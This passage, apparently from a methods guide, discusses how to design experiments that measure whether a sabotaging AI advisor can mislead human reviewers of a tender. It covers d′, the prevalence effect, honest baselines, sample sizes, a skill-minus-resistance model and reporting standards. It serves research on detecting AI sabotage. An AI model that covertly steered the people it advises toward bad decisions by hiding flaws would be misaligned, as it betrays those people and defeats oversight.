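Extra time raised detection in the sabotage group from 30% to 50%, but d′ did not rise. Reviewers became more willing to suspect any advisor without getting better at telling which ones deserved suspicion. An experimenter who looked only at the sabotage group would have missed this.

The conclusion depends on the measure. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 20 points under the short limit and 25 under the long one, a seemingly small improvement. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence reviewers use follows bell curves of equal width for honest advisors and saboteurs. Designers can test this by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a six-point scale and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at each possible cut-off. If the assumption holds, d′ will be roughly the same at every cut-off.

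The formula also fails if no reviewer with an honest advisor is suspicious, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy, which Caruso and colleagues used in their review of search experiments, replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With 21% hits and no false alarms, this correction gives a d′ of 1.77 if there were 100 honest cases but 1.25 if there were 25. Designers should report the raw counts alongside any d′ that relies on it.

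The lack of an honest advisor also limits what the DISARM study can show about warnings. Its labels came from the agent's own plan for each reply, which an outside detector would not have. When the researchers had another language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators. A real warning system would sometimes wrongly flag honest advisors, and only an experiment that includes them could show whether people would believe its warnings.

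### Rare targets

Most reviewers in laboratory experiments encounter sabotage far more often than office staff would. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed about four times as large a share of the tools when tools were rare.

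Caruso and colleagues found a shift towards answering "nothing there", which is a change in the criterion. The shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, while the difference in d′ was only 0.13 and could be due to chance. The shift grew as the gap in frequency widened, and did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the average may be too high.

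The effect appears even when nobody tells people whether they were right, as in Dewis and colleagues' experiment on wandering attention. Feedback probably strengthens it, because people learn how rare the target is from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people count more things as targets when real ones become scarce. Reviewers who see only honest advice might start treating small slips as signs of sabotage.

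Adding more reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that the prevalence effect persisted when researchers pooled several people's judgements of each image. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets that appeared 10% of the time, and pooling more judgements raised the miss rate. If each of seven independent reviewers has a 55% chance of missing a flaw, a majority of them will miss it 61% of the time.

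Some misses happen only because the reviewer clicked too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their responses removed many of the errors. A sabotage experiment could let students withdraw a signature within a minute, if the kind of office being simulated would allow that.

These experiments mostly used pictures that people judge in seconds. The effect would probably have the same direction for a sixty-page tender, but its size may differ.

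### How many advisors should be honest

If each reviewer makes one decision, half of the advisors should be honest. The false-alarm rate affects d′ as much as the hit rate does, so it should be estimated from just as many reviewers. Reviewers can't see the split, so it doesn't change what they expect.

If each reviewer makes several decisions, the share of honest advisors affects how suspicious reviewers become. Those who catch a saboteur in every second tender will soon expect another. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. Some of this rise may be due to practice, but one participant had started to think "there might be a trap in the questions", which shows suspicion of the experiment more than of the advisor.

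Reviewers' alertness after a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence that the order of honest and dishonest advice can matter as much as the proportion.

A safer design sabotages each reviewer at most once, after a run of honest advice. Each student could review eight tenders, the first seven with an honest advisor. On the eighth, half the students would get the saboteur and half would get honest advice again. The second group would provide the honest baseline and the false-alarm rate at the same point in the session. Nobody should learn whether earlier choices were right unless staff in the real office would. With 200 students and thirty minutes per tender, this takes 800 hours of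 reviewing instead of 100.

Practice rounds with planted errors undermine this design because they can change how readily reviewers report errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also raised false alarms.

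False alarms are also a far bigger problem in an office than an experiment with equal numbers of saboteurs and honest advisors suggests. If reviewers suspect 30% of saboteurs and 10% of honest advisors, three out of four suspicions are correct when half of the advisors are saboteurs, but only about one in 330 is correct when one advisor in a thousand is. Staff who investigated every suspicion would soon learn to ignore them.

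## Sizing, analysing and reporting the experiment

Giving half the reviewers an honest advisor doubles the number of groups an experiment needs. Testing a second model doubles it again, and so does adding a second time limit, pay rule or kind of reviewer. Few designers have the resources to test every combination.

### A full design and a cheaper one

A full design for the bus experiment would cross two models, two time limits, two pay rules and two kinds of reviewer (students and procurement officers), and would test every combination with both a sabotaging and an honest advisor. That makes 32 groups, so with 100 people in each, the designers would need 3,200 reviewers, half of them officers. At the earlier wages of €15 an hour for students and €80 for officers, paying each of them for an hour would cost €152,000.

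The groups can be smaller if the designers want only the average effect of each factor, because every reviewer then counts towards every comparison. With 25 people per group, or 800 in all, 200 reviewers would still face each model's sabotaging version. But a single group of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the designers would learn little about any particular combination of factors.

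Crossing everything also works less well when one factor changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes Byar's calculation that estimates of two-way and three-way interactions have four and sixteen times the variance of the separate effects, so equal precision would take four and sixteen times as many people. Statisticians have long disagreed about how much this matters. One critic thought Jerzy Neyman had exaggerated the problem, because researchers identify interactions over a series of experiments and not from a single one. Lubsen and Pocock argued that nobody analysing a factorial trial can ever ignore the question of interactions. Their view fits sabotage experiments better, since designers often want to know whether extra time helps more against one model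 than another.

A cheaper design crosses only model and time, then adds small groups for pay and expertise. Every row in this table includes both a sabotaging and an honest advisor.

| Part | Reviewers and pay | Time limits | Models | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Students with a bonus for correct decisions | Short and long | X and Y | 8 | 800 |
| Pay | Students on a flat fee | Short and long | X | 4 | 200 |
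| Expertise | Officers with a bonus for correct decisions | Long | X | 2 | 100 |

At the same wages, this costs about €23,000. It can't show whether pay matters more against X than against Y, or whether officers lose their advantage when they are in a hurry. The small groups also make the estimates imprecise. With 50 officers per advisor, the margin of error on excess sabotage would be about 17 points.

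Testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people is especially hard with small groups. According to *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023), such a test needs 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)) times as many people as a test of the effect itself, where *r* is one group's share of the sample. The factor is 4 if half the reviewers are officers and about 11 if a tenth are. The cheaper design could therefore detect a very large advantage of officers over students, but not a modest one.

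### Skill minus resistance

The simplest statistical model of the results gives each AI model a number for skill and each kind of reviewer a number for resistance. If *p* is the sabotage rate,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = skill − resistance

resistance = base + time + pay + expertise

The left side of the first line is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when *p* is 50%, 0.41 when *p* is 60% and −1.10 when *p* is 25%. The terms for time, pay and expertise show how much a longer limit, a bonus or professional knowledge adds to resistance. The base covers everything else, including how hard the tender is to check. Test psychologists call this the Rasch model, which is the item response formula with the sharpness *a* set to 1.

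Adding 2 to every model's skill and 2 to the base leaves every predicted rate unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the absolute level of skill. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) therefore requires an extra condition to fix the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

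A sabotage experiment needs a fixed reference group of reviewers for the same purpose. The designers might set resistance to zero for students who are offered a bonus and have ten minutes to review the bus tender. A skill score of 0.41 would then mean that the model succeeds against those students 60% of the time. Scores from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same kind of reviewers and the same tender, or tested at least one model in common.

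A shared statistical model can still give misleading results. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives an example in which a group's average ability rises by 0.8 without changing any predicted answer, because the question parameters shift to match. Researchers can separate a change in ability from a change in the questions only with an anchor, a question known to work the same way for both groups. When designers repeat a sabotage experiment a year later, the old AI model can serve as the anchor. But if reviewers have learned to recognise that model's style, its sabotage rate will fall, the reviewers will look more resistant to other models than they are, and the new model's skill score will be too high.

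The formula also assumes that the difference between two models' skills is the same whoever reviews their advice. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) calls the equivalent principle in testing "specific objectivity": a comparison of two students should not depend on which questions they answered. If extra time raises resistance more against X than against Y (a model-by-time interaction), the principle fails and no single skill score per model can fit the results. Ho and colleagues found such departures in ordinary benchmarks. For example, several Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

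### How many reviewers

Suppose X and Y have these sabotage rates.

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 25% |
| Model Y | 40% | 20% |
| Gap | 20 points | 5 points |

The number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the groups) / (difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. Squaring the sum of their unrounded values gives 7.85.

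Detecting the 20-point gap under the short limit takes two groups. Their variances sum to 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 94.2, or about 95 people per group and 190 in all. A slightly more exact formula by Fleiss, which *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) uses, gives 97 per group.

To detect that the gap shrinks by 15 points, the experimenters need all four groups. The groups' variances sum to 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.1875 + 0.16 = 0.8275, so each group needs 7.85 × 0.8275 / 0.0225 = 288.7 people, or about 290, for a total of 1,160. That is six times as many people as it takes to detect the gap itself.

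Even this is a favourable case, because the gap nearly disappears. If Y's rate under the long limit were 13%, the gap would shrink only from 20 points to 12, and detecting the change would take about 960 people per group. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman derives the 16 by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the average effect's, and raising it to the same level takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

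A small experiment that finds an interaction will probably overestimate it. With 95 people per group, the designers would have only a 36% chance of detecting the 15-point shrinkage. An estimate would have to exceed 18 points to be statistically significant, and the significant estimates would average about 25 points.

The designers have to test whether the gap changes between the two limits. Researchers sometimes avoid the large sample this requires by testing the gap separately under each limit. If it is significant under the short limit but not the long one, they conclude that time made the difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this as a common mistake. If the gap were really 20 points under both limits and each test had 80% power, only one of the two tests would be significant in 32% of experiments, although time had no effect on the gap.

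A non-significant gap under the long time limit would not show that the models are equal, because detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,090 people per group.

All these figures compare sabotage rates directly. Comparing excess sabotage takes more people, because the honest baselines add their own error. If the baseline were 30% under the short limit and 18% under the long one for both models, detecting a 20-point gap in excess sabotage would take about 177 people in each of four groups, or 708 in all. Detecting that the gap shrinks by 15 points would take about 540 in each of eight groups, or 4,300 in all. The core of the cheaper design, with 100 people per group, is therefore large enough to show that X has a higher sabotage rate than Y under the short limit, but far too small to show that extra time changes the gap.

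Testing several effects at once further increases the sample size needed. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) works through an example with two main effects and their interaction. A sample of 720 was enough for 80% power when each test had its own 5% error rate, but controlling the chance of any false finding among the three tests required 1,056. Designers can reduce this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

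Researchers should also recruit more people than the formula gives. Swaroop and colleagues recruited 403 people for their second experiment but analysed 316, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions. At the same rate of loss, researchers would need to recruit about 1,480 people to end up with 1,160 reviewers.

### Points or log-odds

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. In log-odds, the gap between X and Y is 0.81 under the short limit and 0.29 under the long one, so it shrinks by 0.52. The sample-size formula for log-odds uses 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Detecting this shrinkage takes about 570 people per group, twice as many as detecting the interaction in percentage points with the same four rates.

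The reason is that some of the shrinkage in points would happen even if the difference in skill stayed the same. If extra time cut X's rate to 25% and the gap stayed at 0.81 in log-odds, Y's rate would fall to about 13%. The gap in points would still drop from 20 to 12, because both rates are closer to zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls this a "mechanical" interaction and distinguishes it from a "conceptual" one, in which the factors really influence each other. The ratio of the two rates would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, so an experimenter could truthfully report that extra time narrowed X's lead in points, left it unchanged in log-odds or widened it as a ratio.

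Simonsohn advises choosing the scale to fit the question. An office that wants to know how many bad contracts it would sign needs percentage points. A researcher studying something the outcome measures only indirectly, such as skill, should use log-odds. But skill need not follow log-odds exactly. For example, when two advisors differ only in persuasiveness, the ratio of their rates stays constant while the gap in log-odds varies.

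Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the driver was doing 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes at 60 km/h, so the same change in speed produces different changes in time. They explain that a suitable change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines don't cross, but none in which they do.

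Model X's lead over Y shrinks on the log-odds scale, which rules out giving each model a single skill score on that scale. X still leads under both time limits, so its lead could be constant on another scale. If Y overtook X under the long limit, no scale could give each model one score that held for both limits.

### Several decisions by one person

Asking each reviewer for several decisions enlarges the sample less than it appears to. Sabour and colleagues calculated that they needed 246 decisions about money and 246 about emotional problems. Since each participant made three, they set a minimum of 164 people, which treats three decisions by one person as equivalent to one decision from each of three people.

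Several decisions from one person carry less information than the same number of independent decisions, because someone who trusts the advisor once will probably do so again. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted their over-reliance in the second. If *k* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is the total number of decisions divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With three decisions per person and a correlation of 0.3, 246 decisions carry as much information as about 154 independent ones.

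The analysis can allow for correlation between a reviewer's decisions by giving each reviewer a separate baseline tendency to be misled. Sabour and colleagues did this, and also gave each scenario its own baseline, when they studied which personal traits predicted harmful choices. But for the main comparison of rates they used chi-squared tests, which treat all decisions as independent.

Correcting for repeated decisions by the same person is harder with few people, as in most expert groups. Lijo simulated studies of time saved by AI in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time when they ignored who had done each task, and 91% when they were calculated by resampling whole workers. Only a method that left out one worker at a time, with an adjustment for the small number of workers, reached 95%.

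Using only one tender file causes the same problem. An experiment with 1,160 reviewers would estimate the sabotage rate for that file precisely, but it wouldn't show how much the rate varies between files. Randomly assigning four files within every group would at least show whether X's lead depends on a single well-placed clause.

### From patterns to conclusions

The table lists patterns that a crossed experiment might find in excess sabotage.

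| Pattern | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The excess vanishes with time | These reviewers can catch the flaw, and haste caused the high rate | Long sessions tired people and raised the honest baseline |
| The excess persists with time | The model hides flaws that these reviewers don't recognise | Nobody could have checked the advice, or reviewers left the extra time unused |
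| The excess falls only when time and pay rise together | Reviewers need both the opportunity and a reason to check | The result is chance, or the bonus made reviewers reject advice indiscriminately |
| Experts resist and novices do not | The model depends on reviewers lacking knowledge | The flaw was where experts always look, or the experts were better motivated |
| The ranking of two models reverses | The order of skill depends on the review time | The result is chance, or one model's long replies used up the short limit |

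A smaller excess is good news only if it comes mainly from a lower sabotage rate. Suppose that, with a longer time limit, the sabotage rate fell from 46% to 41% while the honest baseline rose from 18% to 38%. The excess would drop from 28 points to 3, but reviewers would be catching hardly any more sabotage.

If the excess persists when students have more time, the designers should first check whether the task was possible. If the tender file left out the battery price, even a careful student could not compare the bids. An honest advisor that knew the price would still lead students to North, and a saboteur that kept quiet about it would lead them to South, so the excess would stay high however long they read. The designers could detect this problem by running a group with no advisor and no time limit. They also need enough data to conclude that the excess stayed the same. With 100 people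 per group, a fall from 28 points to 26 has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true fall could be as large as 19.

The stopping rule for checking predicts a joint effect of time and pay, but this is hard to confirm. Even for the raw sabotage rate, the cheaper design would estimate the joint effect with a margin of error of about 23 points. The honest groups would show whether the bonus also led reviewers to reject good advice.

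If officers resist and students don't, the designers could move the flaw from the guarantee terms to a part of the file that officers rarely read. Officers who still catch it are probably using their knowledge of buses, not just habit. Paying both groups the same proportion of their normal wages makes motivation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because officers may care more about looking competent.

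A reversal of the gap is easier to establish than a modest shrinkage because the gap changes more. For the reversal in the earlier example (72% to 57% among hurried reviewers, 24% to 45% among careful ones), about 165 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting both gaps. Timing the chat separately from the checking would show whether long replies had caused the reversal.

### What to report

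Readers can't weigh these rival explanations without details that developers often omit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers who compare a model with people should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

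A report on a decision-sabotage experiment should give:

- **The advisors.** The model version, the full instructions for the sabotaging and honest advisors, and some complete conversations.
- **The decision.** The reading material, the flaw, and how often people with no advisor and no time limit chose correctly.
- **The reviewers.** Their number, experience and source, the tools they could use, and which conditions the researchers assigned at random.
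- **The time limit and the time used.** When the clock started, whether it included the chat, and the median and spread of time spent on the chat and on the file in each group.
- **The share of reviewers whom the deadline cut off.** This figure should come with the rule for unfinished decisions.
- **The pay.** The exact rule, when reviewers learned of it, and how many could recall it afterwards.
- **Raw counts for every group, including the honest ones.** Akbulut and colleagues published the counts behind their odds ratios, which lets readers convert the results to any scale.
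- **Suspicion.** The wording and timing of the questions, and the number of false alarms.
- **Repeated decisions.** How many each person made, in what order, whether they learned the results, and how the analysis allowed for decisions by the same person.
- **Exclusions.** The number in each group and the reasons. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles. In a sabotage experiment, a rule like that could remove the hurried reviewers whom the short limit was meant to produce, so the results should appear with and without them.
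- **The plan.** The main comparison, its scale and its power, all fixed before the first reviewer started, with a clear label on any analysis that the researchers added later.
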